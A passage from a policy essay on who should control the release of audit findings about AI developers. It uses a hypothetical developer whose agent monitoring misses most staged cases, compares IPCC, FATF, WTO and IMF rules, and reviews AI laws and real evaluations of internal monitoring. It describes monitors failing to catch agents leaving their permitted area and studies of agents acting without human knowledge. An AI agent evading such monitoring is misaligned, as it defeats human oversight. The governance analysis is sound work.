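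The worry about speeding up others can also apply to conclusions. If a team concluded that one particular training method had doubled A's pace, competitors would learn from that sentence alone which method to pursue. Even a bare statement that AI has made a company's research much faster might encourage competitors to invest in the same thing. Anthropic nevertheless let METR publish its estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but withheld much of the explanation. This suggests that Anthropic saw most of the danger in the facts behind the estimate.

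Many statements in an audit report are difficult to classify because they are both sensitive facts and findings. "A's monitoring fails mainly on long tasks" is a conclusion from the twenty-eight logs, and it is also evidence for the larger conclusion that A cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their permitted area. The team would call it a finding even though A would consider it a sensitive fact. METR met this problem in its audit of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the key findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Nuclear inspectors have an easier time because they can often report that material is missing without describing the plant that lost it.

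If a rule lets the audited party control the release of facts but not conclusions, someone else needs to decide which statements are facts. Otherwise the audited party can withhold the findings one by one, calling each a sensitive detail, until the auditors can publish their conclusion but not the evidence for it.

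## The case for release by collective decision

The joint body's members could settle such disputes themselves. They sent the team to examine Developer A, and some of them will act on the team's findings. If findings belong to the body, the team's draft is only a proposal until the chair or the members approve it.

Members can improve a report in ways that neither the team nor A can alone. They read many reports, while a team may write only one, so they can compare the team's methods with those in earlier reports and ask about weaknesses that A would rather not discuss. For instance, if the team staged only easy cases, B's engineers have a reason to say so.

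Rivals also need to know that the body will treat them alike. Suppose one team writes that A "cannot reliably tell" when its agents leave their permitted area, and a month later another team gets the same result for B but writes that B's monitoring "has room for improvement". A could fairly complain, and only someone who had read both drafts could have prevented the inconsistency.

A finding also carries more weight if governments and competitors have accepted it. If A's home state has approved the sentence about A's monitoring, its diplomats can't easily call the team biased afterwards. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about scientific reports in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. They want the United Nations to produce one with deep involvement from member states, because that can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy.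 But they also want independent scientists to lead a separate annual report on advanced AI, which could move faster and go into more technical depth. An audit of A's monitoring is more like the second report, since it is narrow, technical and urgent.

### How existing bodies decide

Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in two parts, a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments approve the summary line by line, by consensus, but they only "accept" the long report. Acceptance, as the IPCC (2018) defines it, means that governments have not discussed the text line by line but that it still gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

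Authors therefore keep control of the long report, but not full control. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the long report can be changed after acceptance if this is needed to keep it consistent with the summary. IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, makes lead authors responsible for their chapters but has them edit those chapters to match the summary that governments approved.

If the joint body copied the IPCC's system, the team would keep its full account of the forty cases, and seven members, including A, would negotiate a two-page summary. A would have little reason to contest details in the full account if it could soften the summary. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) reports that the summary is the most widely read part of an IPCC report and that its messages reach the media and ministers' speeches. Line-by-line approval is also exhausting. IISD reported that the IPCC's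 March 2023 session ended 49 hours late. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes large emitters and fossil fuel producers weakening the summary's message.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) protects its report authors better. Its members set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and assess one another's compliance. The FATF's president picks the assessors, and the assessed country has no say. The assessors visit the country, draft a report with ratings, and consider the country's comments. They alone decide which text goes to the Plenary, the meeting of all members. There, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, members can overrule a finding or a rating only by consensus, so the assessors' version stands if members disagree with one another. The assessed country has no vote.

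The FATF's procedures for its fifth round of evaluations, in a version issued before that round began, give a detailed example. The country has four weeks to comment on the first draft and can comment again on the second. Reviewers check whether the analysis supports the ratings and whether the report contradicts earlier decisions, but they can't change the report. The Plenary then spends an average of three to four hours on key issues, usually five and never more than seven. It must consider the need for consistency between reports, which is the protection A would want against softer wording for B. The Plenary adopts the final text as a report of the FATF, "and not simply a report by the assessors".

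The Financial Action Task Force publishes every evaluation of a country. After it adopts a report, members and observers have two weeks to object. It ordinarily publishes the report within six weeks of adoption, unless at least two of them, not counting the assessed country, raise the same serious problem, such as ratings that clearly don't follow from the analysis.

The FATF makes it easier to criticise a country than to warn others about it. One friendly member could not block the original evaluation, but could presumably block a later public statement against a country that makes too little progress, because that statement requires consensus. A joint AI body could sensibly do the same and require less agreement to publish that A misses most cases than to suspend A.

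The FATF's timetable would be much harder to copy. At least 27 weeks normally pass between the end of the visit and the Plenary discussion, so the public may wait nearly eight months for the findings. The wait can be longer, as with a report on Latvia that a joint plenary of the FATF and MONEYVAL, its European counterpart, adopted in June 2025. The FATF (2025) expected publication late that year.

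A country's banking supervision probably changes slowly enough for that to be tolerable, but AI models change too quickly. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should reassess a finding about a model when the developer deploys an updated version. On the FATF's timetable, a joint body would often publish findings about systems that A had already replaced.

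The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes reports even harder to block than the FATF does. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, members could adopt a panel's report on a dispute only by consensus, so a dissatisfied party could block it (Palmeter and Mavroidis, 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). WTO members now adopt a report unless there is a consensus against it, a rule called reverse consensus. To block a report, the losing country would have to persuade even the winner to reject it.

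WTO members adopt a panel's report between 20 and 60 days after it is circulated to them, according to Beijing Review's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process* (2013). Reverse consensus therefore determines whether they adopt the report, not whether they can read it. A joint AI body could likewise send the finding about A to every member at once and vote later on whether to adopt it. The WTO also normally keeps citizens of the disputing countries off the panel, according to *Dispute Settlement Procedures under WTO*, a guide from Japan's economy ministry (METI).

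From December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals, so even under reverse consensus a losing party could prevent a report's adoption by appealing first. If a joint AI body allowed appeals, it would need a rule for releasing the report when nobody hears the appeal in time.

### Seven votes on one report

Suppose that the team's report on A is sound. A approves its release with probability 0.2, each of the other six members approves with probability 0.9, and everyone decides independently. If release requires all seven votes, its probability is 0.2 × 0.9⁶, or about 11 per cent. Removing A's vote raises it to 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. That is still little better than an even chance, even though each of the six is very likely to approve. Much of the problem with requiring unanimity comes from the number of vetoes, even when most members mean well.

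In the seven-member body, a simple majority of four votes releases the report about 99 per cent of the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests a stricter majority for a UN panel on AI. The panel's Advisory Council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it or amend its wording by a two-thirds majority. In the seven-member body, two-thirds means five votes, which gives a 91 per cent chance of release. Under reverse consensus, the report fails only if all seven members vote against it, and the chance of that is less than one in a million (0.8 × 0.1⁶).

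These figures depend heavily on members voting independently. Members of a real body will have allies and will remember who voted against them last time. The four developers might vote together because each expects an audit of its own and wants a lenient precedent. If B, C and D follow A, the four vote as a group and approve release with probability 0.2.

Some alliances would make release more likely, such as one in which the three states and B always vote together and approve as a group with probability 0.9. The table gives the chance of release in each case, with everyone outside the alliance still voting independently.

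| Rule for release | All vote independently | Three states and B vote together | Four developers vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven must approve | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| All except A must approve | 53% | 73% | 15% |
| Five of seven must approve | 91% | 89% | 20% |
| Four of seven must approve | 99% | 90% | 20% |
| Reverse consensus | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Alliances slightly help a report that needs unanimous approval, because there are fewer independent chances of an objection. They hurt a report that needs a simple majority, because four allies can decide the result. When the developers vote together, a simple majority releases the report only 20 per cent of the time, hardly more often than unanimity does. Removing A's vote doesn't help either, since its allies can still veto the report. The FATF's rule against voting on one's own evaluation is sensible, but it works mainly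 because members also need consensus to overrule the assessors.

The alliance would also undermine equal treatment. Under a simple majority, the four developers could release every report about the three states and block every report about themselves. Requiring five votes for release would stop them from releasing reports about the states on their own, but they could still block reports about themselves. Reverse consensus would prevent both abuses, because the developers could not block a report alone and their support would add little to a report's chance of release, which would already be almost certain.

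Supporters of collective decision may fairly reply that a rule which releases everything gives members no control over quality. Suppose the team's work was badly flawed, and each of the six other members would approve its report with probability 0.3, while A's probability stays at 0.2. A simple majority would release the flawed report about 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent under reverse consensus.

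Readers should therefore have more confidence in a report released under a majority rule than in one released under reverse consensus. If they think four in five of the team's drafts are sound, approval by a simple majority should raise their confidence in a draft from 80 to about 97 per cent. Release under reverse consensus should raise it only to about 82 per cent. Requiring approval from all seven would make readers almost certain that a released report was sound, but the body would withhold nearly nine in ten sound reports.

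This advantage depends on members voting on each report's merits. If the four developers vote together and approve one report in five regardless of quality, a simple majority passes sound and flawed reports equally often. Release then gives readers no evidence about quality, so their estimate should stay at 80 per cent. A body with such an alliance would suppress most reports without making the released ones more reliable.

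It would be better to use reverse consensus and publish how each member voted, with reasons from those who voted against. If six of seven members approved the finding about A, readers would know that it had broad support. If six opposed it, readers would know to be careful, and they could judge whether the objections concerned the team's method or only its conclusion. The body would still influence how much people trusted the report, but it would have to do so openly.

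### What the chair may do with a draft

A voting rule matters only if the report reaches a vote, and the chair usually controls the agenda. The chair of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on advanced AI, had even more power. Under the first edition's principles, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final say on scope, choice of writers and exact wording. A panel of experts nominated by governments and the UN commented on drafts. If they could not agree, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

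The government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, to lead the report. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, states that the independent experts, led by the chair, collectively had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026).

This arrangement spares the writers from negotiating each line with some thirty governments, but it is a poor precedent for letting a chair withhold audit findings. The AI Safety Report synthesizes scientific literature, so if the chair had left out an important study, its authors could have complained publicly. Outsiders may never learn that the finding about A's monitoring existed if the chair of a joint body leaves it out. The AI Safety Report also has no audited party with a strong interest in removing a particular sentence.

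A chair can do most of the useful quality control with only the power to return a draft for correction, which gives her no control over its conclusion. Suppose she notices that the draft includes the six misses from monitoring that A had already replaced. She sends it back with written reasons, and the team has ten days to drop those cases or explain why it won't. After that, the report goes to the members with her reasons attached, whatever the team has decided.

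If she may return the draft any number of times, she can delay it indefinitely. Suppose the members must decide within forty days whether to let A's new agents work on their own systems. Four returns of ten days each would take all forty days, even if every comment was reasonable. A delay also keeps the finding secret without a vote, so nobody has to defend the secrecy. If the rules allow her to hold a report, they should require her to announce the end date when the hold begins.

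A chair who may suppress reports can make the voting rule almost irrelevant. If she passes on unfavourable reports seven times in ten, no voting rule can raise their chance of release above 70 per cent. The chance falls from 99 to about 69 per cent under a simple majority, and from near certainty to 70 per cent under reverse consensus.

One remedy is to let any two members put a report on the agenda over the chair's objection. Suppose the chair refuses to act and all four developers support her. If each of the three states independently has a 90 per cent chance of insisting, at least two will insist about 97 per cent of the time. The report would then be released under reverse consensus, because the states that forced the vote would presumably not vote against it.

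The FATF gives the co-chairs of its evaluation working group a safer kind of discretion, because they can dismiss a late objection to an adopted report but can't block the report on their own. If they decide the objection isn't serious enough to consider, the Plenary receives a paper explaining why, and the FATF publishes the report. If they think it may be serious enough, the objection goes to the working group and, if the group agrees, to the Plenary.

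### What proposals for AI bodies provide

Researchers have thought a lot about how an international body might detect violations of an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to check one another's claims, including physical inspections of data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would eventually try out such inspections.

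The institutions have received less attention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves their design to future research, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the field has not yet examined many implementation questions in detail. Those questions seem to include who may publish a finding.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is unusually specific about who decides. The United States and China would form an Executive Council and could add other members later. The council could initiate action only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates verification. That body would share information about declared training runs with both governments. But the articles on the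 coalition's institutions, on AI training and on chips contain no procedure for telling the public what inspectors found.

If publishing a finding counted as a decision of the technical body, the government of the country concerned could veto it. With the same probabilities as before, a finding about an American developer would get past both governments only 18 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9). The Director-General, who heads the technical body, would be in a weak position to resist because the council appoints and can recall them.

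Under the draft, when waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change certain technical limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A similar rule could work for secrecy, though not for publication, because nobody can take back a published finding. The Director-General could hold a finding back for thirty days, and the hold would lapse unless both governments agreed to extend it. If the American government wanted an extension with probability 0.8 and the Chinese government, independently, with probability 0.1, the finding would come out after thirty days about 92 per cent of the time.

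## The case for a full restricted report and a shorter public one

A fourth view is that different readers should receive different versions of a report, at different times. The members of the joint body, or a regulator, receive the full report, and the public receives the conclusions with limited redactions. The rules name the recipients and set the deadlines before any audit begins, so nobody can read a report and then decide whether to release it.

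The case for two reports starts from the different ways people use audit findings. Developer B has to decide whether A's agents may work on its systems, so it may need to know which kinds of cases A's monitoring missed. Most of A's customers only need to know that the monitoring missed twenty-eight of forty cases. Someone trying to misuse A's agents would want the same details as B. If everyone gets the same report, either the attacker will learn too much or B will learn too little.

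In the audit of A, the team could send the full report to A and the other six members on the same day. A would then have fourteen days to point out errors and add comments. On day 30 the body would publish the conclusion, the miss rate, A's comments, and a note of what it has left out and why. On day 120, by which time A should have repaired its monitoring, the body would add a description of how the monitoring failed. If A objected to a sentence, someone who has the full report would rule on that sentence, and the body would publish the rest on time.

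Members should find such rules easier to accept before they know whose report will be embarrassing. If the body audits each of its seven members once a year, each member will be the subject of one report and a reader of the other six. That gives members a reason to prefer rules that serve readers, though the reason is weaker for a member that expects its own report to be the worst.

A restricted report also lets somebody other than A see what A cut. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, pointed out that the public knows about the hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies disclosed them. A regulator that received every full report would learn what the auditors had found without depending on such disclosures.

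### Four systems that divide what they release

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to set out how it will make them or why it won't.

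Under Article 42, the platform then sends the audit report and its response to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publishes both within three months of receiving the audit. It may cut confidential information from the public version, along with anything that could weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. But it must give the regulators the complete text and its reasons for the cuts.

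Under such a rule, Developer A could still remove its miss rate from the public version, but a regulator would have both the number and A's reason for removing it. The two articles set no procedure or deadline for challenging a removal, so the regulator would have to use its general enforcement powers.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of a firm's audits and assess its quality control, the procedures it uses to make sure its audits are sound. The firm can respond to a draft of the inspection report. The board sends the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and state regulators, and publishes the deficiencies it found in particular audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality control private for twelve months. If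 the firm corrects the problems to the board's satisfaction within that time, those criticisms never become public.

The prospect of permanent secrecy gives the firm a strong reason to make repairs, but a joint AI body should be careful about copying this arrangement. The finding that A "cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their permitted area" is a criticism of a control system, so the most important sentence in the report would be in the private part. If A repaired its monitoring in the eleventh month, its customers would never learn that they had relied on broken monitoring for most of a year.

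The twelve-month deadline also applies only to the firm's repairs, not to the board's judgment of them. The board criticised Deloitte's quality control in a May 2008 report but did not publish those criticisms until October 2011. An AI body could keep the incentive to make repairs and avoid most of the harm by publishing its conclusion at once and withholding only the description of the weakness, for much less than a year.

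The rules for air accident investigations let other states dissent from a report but not veto it. They are set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains. The state where the accident happened usually investigates. It sends its draft report to other states with a direct interest, such as the airline's home state and the state where the aircraft was built. They have sixty days to comment and may not circulate the draft without the investigating state's consent. The investigating state must then either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comments.

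Under Annex 13, the final report should be public within twelve months of the accident if possible, and if it is late, the investigating state should publish an interim statement on each anniversary. Annex 13 also protects evidence such as cockpit recordings and witness statements, which investigators should include only where they are needed for the analysis. A similar rule for AI would let A's home state write that the forty cases were unrealistic, and readers would see that objection with the finding. The main weakness of Annex 13 is that the investigating state can still hold back a report. In a joint body, the team or the secretariat could do the same unless the rules required automatic publication on a fixed date.

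The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has long shared candid reports among rival countries. Its economists visit most member countries about once a year and write a report on each economy for the IMF's Executive Board, where directors represent all the members, including the United States and China. The IMF then normally publishes the report, but the country may first ask it to delete highly market-sensitive material, such as staff views on where the exchange rate is heading, or material that would reveal the country's policy plans too early. The country may not have a passage deleted merely because it is politically embarrassing.

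Publishing market-sensitive material can cause the harm it warns of, and so can publishing an unrepaired weakness in A's monitoring. The IMF's narrow grounds for deletion would therefore suit an AI body well. But an IMF member can also refuse to let the IMF publish the report, even though the IMF presumes that it will agree. If an AI body copied that right of refusal, A could suppress the whole report even though it could not delete a single sentence for being embarrassing.

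### What the AI laws require

Most AI laws provide more clearly for a public version of the report than for a full version that the company must give to anyone outside it. The table shows the position in December 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act is only a bill.

| Law or code | Who must get the full report | What the public must get | Who redacts | Who reviews redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office gets the developer's own risk report, with evaluators' reports if confidentiality terms allow | A summary of the developer's report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The developer | No specific procedure |
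| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | The developer | Nobody named |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The audited company, if it chooses to have an audit | Information about auditors and their methods | The verifier, in its yearly report on methods | Nobody named |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit report | Not applicable | Not applicable |
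| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer and the Commerce Department | A summary and a redacted audit report | The developer | No specific procedure |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier's assessment | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time | A summary and a redacted assessment | The developer | The Commerce Department |

The EU comes close to giving a regulator complete information. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the trade secrets and other sensitive information they obtain confidential. Article 55 extends this protection to what they learn about the models that pose the greatest risks. The 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets out what developers report.

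A developer that signs must give the AI Office a report on each such model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer must include any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and leave those evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. The public gets a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make its safeguards less effective.

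So the contract between A and its evaluators still matters, because if it makes their report confidential, the AI Office may have to rely on A's account of the tests. The AI Office is also working on how to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such scores could help the office judge whose reports to trust.

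Illinois is the only American state that requires yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them of companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, but the company can insist that the auditor read documents on the premises and take no copies.

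If A's framework promised effective monitoring, the auditor could report the twenty-eight misses as a material deviation. A would then have thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

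The Illinois Act's weakness is that it in effect adopts the shorter public report without the full restricted one. A sends the same redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access to the report. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the regulators' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected regulators to receive some, but nothing in it requires A to hand one over. A only has to keep its own unredacted copy until five years after it stops deploying the model. The attorney general can sue over a report that does not comply, but would first have to suspect that something important had been redacted.

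California's two laws, both enacted on 9 September 2026, mostly regulate auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, but does not require any developer to hire one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Each year, a designated verifier reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes in how it is run, but not on what it found at any company. It may redact that report on much the same grounds as a developer in Illinois, and must explain its redactions.

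AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and sets standards for their independence. A registered auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty to publish it. A Californian could therefore look up Developer A's auditor and report misconduct by that auditor, but might never see the audit.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much closer to the view in this section. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support, and in September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

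The bill would require two kinds of audit. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but a company that redacts the published report would have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, which is a harder test than whether the company did what it had promised.

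The verifier reports at least every six months. Its report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer, A, at the same time, so A could not see the final version first and negotiate over its wording before the government read it. Within fourteen days A must tell the verifier how it will correct any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. By day 30 A must publish a summary and a redacted report.

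The Under Secretary, the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general can trigger a review if they think a redaction goes too far. The Under Secretary then has thirty days to decide whether the redaction was allowed, and may read the full report to do so. The verifier can't request a review, but it may refer violations of the bill's verification rules, presumably including improper redactions, to the attorney general.

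A would have a good argument in such a dispute, because the bill lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and A's monitoring is one of these. A could cite this provision to remove its miss rate, and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether the redaction was "reasonably necessary". A rule that the public version must always include the overall conclusion would settle the matter in advance.

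The timing of reports creates a second gap. When a verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, but the duty to publish applies only to regular reports. Suppose a favourable report on A comes out in January, and in February the verifier discovers the twenty-eight misses. The government would know within a week, but the public could go on relying on the January report until A published the next regular one, which might be in July or August.

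### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose more than forty authors include staff of several evaluators, also proposes different reports for different readers. Companies' boards and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators "in some cases". Auditors and companies could publish summarised or redacted versions for everyone else. The audited company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

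Sending the report to the board prevents A's managers from hiding a bad audit from their own directors, but it does little for Developer B. The proposal covers audits of single companies, and its outside readers include users, investors, insurers and policymakers. A joint body would have to add its members to that list, and it could not limit a regulator's access to "some cases" if it wanted someone to check the redactions.

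The proposal would also make a short public report more informative by having every report follow a standard structure and state one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says, while at the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception. If a public summary says that the team found no serious weakness in A's monitoring, readers can discount that heavily when the assurance level shows that the team mostly took A's word for it.

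Findings would also come with the conditions under which they hold, and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. If A replaced its monitoring, the finding about the twenty-eight misses would no longer count against it. The same rule would stop A from advertising a favourable finding about a system it had since changed. If the body also had to announce publicly that a finding had lapsed, the rule would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act.

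### Whether the restricted readers can do their job

The public has to trust whoever holds the full report to notice improper redactions and act on them. In the earlier example, the audit was right nine times in ten. A favourable report justified 90 per cent confidence in A's monitoring if nobody could alter the report, but only 50 per cent if A could remove unfavourable findings.

Suppose A tries to strike every unfavourable finding, but a regulator compares the two versions and restores 80 per cent of them. A report that looks favourable then justifies about 77 per cent confidence. If the regulator restores only half, because it is overworked or too friendly with A, the figure falls to about 63 per cent. If the regulator is captured and restores none, the figure returns to 50 per cent, and readers may not realise that it has.

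The FRONTIER Act would have one official, the Under Secretary, license the verifiers, receive their reports and decide disputes over redactions. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American business, would appoint that official. State attorneys general could ask for a review but could not overrule the result, and the bill's provision on these disputes does not require anyone to announce the result.

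A second reviewer would help if it were independent of the first. If two reviewers each restored half of the struck findings and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would restore three-quarters, bringing the reader's confidence to about 74 per cent. If both answer to the same minister, the second may add nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could, for example, revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could plausibly check redactions too.

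Every extra reader of the full report is also another person who could leak it. Suppose each reader has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. If three people at a regulator read the report, the chance of a leak is about 3 per cent. If five people from each of the seven members read it, the chance is about 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sending the full report to all members is much riskier than sending it to one office, even if every reader is fairly reliable.

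Leaks can also go to the organization being inspected. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that arose partly from stolen information. The firm had hired former employees of the accounting board and had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In the AI example, this would be like A learning in advance which forty cases the team would stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, and the KPMG affair suggests that the regulator's staff need them too.

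Some members of the joint body who would receive the full report are also A's competitors or its government's adversaries. B could use the report to improve its own monitoring or to win over A's customers. A rival state could use it to get past A's monitoring. Rivals can share frank assessments of one another, as they do in the IMF, but a report on a country's budget is less useful to an attacker than a list of the actions that A fails to detect.

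Giving the full report only to A's home government would protect the details better. But the other members would then have to trust a government that may want A to succeed. China would probably not accept an assurance about an American developer that only the US Commerce Department could check, and the United States would probably reject the same arrangement for a Chinese developer.

A third version of the report may be the best compromise. All members would receive the conclusion, the method, the results for each broad type of case and the reason for every omission. The logs would stay on A's premises, where inspectors from more than one state could read them and confirm that the results were right. B would learn that A's monitoring fails mainly on long tasks, so it could keep A's agents off those tasks, but it would not learn how to evade the monitoring. The drawback is that somebody must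 decide what belongs in each version, and A will want to argue about two sets of omissions instead of one.

### When the public version misleads

Even an honest full report can have a misleading summary. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the summary of its own audit. A could write that the auditor "confirmed that A monitors its agents continuously and recommended further improvements". Both statements could be true of a system that misses twenty-eight of forty cases. The redacted report would be on the same website, but few people would read it, and A might have redacted the number of missed cases.

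The Illinois law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their safety frameworks, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A misleading summary could therefore be illegal. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. The FRONTIER Act's transparency and verification provisions prohibit misleading statements in some of the reports developers must write, but those prohibitions do not mention the public summary of an audit.

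It would be safer for the team to write both versions itself, at the same time. The body could require the public version to state A's original claim, the number of cases, the number of misses and the conclusion in the same words as the full report. Any member with both documents could then check in a minute, without technical knowledge, that the conclusions match.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier's lead assessor must sign the full report to certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material. The assessor could also sign the public version to certify that the redactions do not change the report's meaning. If A cut so much that the assessor refused to sign, A would have to publish the public version unsigned, and readers would know to be suspicious.

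## Whether redaction by developers has changed what readers can conclude

If Developer A could edit the report on its monitoring, readers might never learn of the finding. They might read that A "cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their permitted area" without seeing the twenty-eight misses that support that conclusion. Or they might see the misses but read the milder conclusion that A's monitoring "has room for improvement".

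Reports on real developers since August 2025 include important conclusions but omit most of the evidence for them, and evaluators have acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims. No published case shows a developer suppressing a conclusion outright, but this is weak evidence that none has done so, because a fully suppressed finding would leave no trace.

### How the terms have changed

Developers had the least to protect when they tested each other's public models. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published its findings on the other's models. Both had relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for false answers. OpenAI pointed to improvements in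 GPT-5, which it had released after the tests. Neither company is known to have redacted the other's report, and anyone who doubted the results could try the same models.

Stricter terms applied to unreleased models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies that summer, that evaluators could freely publish their own tests of a released model but needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say over what its system cards included. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that August seems to have lost little to redaction. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

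The terms improved with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. But no company could veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft only a week before publication, to notify them.

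OpenAI again had an approval right five weeks later, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had different terms. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, three researchers visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They could describe the general scope and terms of the job, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. If they could not agree on how to describe an important one, a statement at the top of the report would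 warn readers.

In those same weeks, METR and Redwood were testing OpenAI's internal monitoring under much tighter terms. CNA reports that from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

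The same two nonprofits, working at the same company in the same month, could mark redactions in one report but not in the other. The difference may reflect the subject, since a report on monitoring is more useful to an attacker. But it also shows how much depends on what the nonprofits and the company negotiate for each job.

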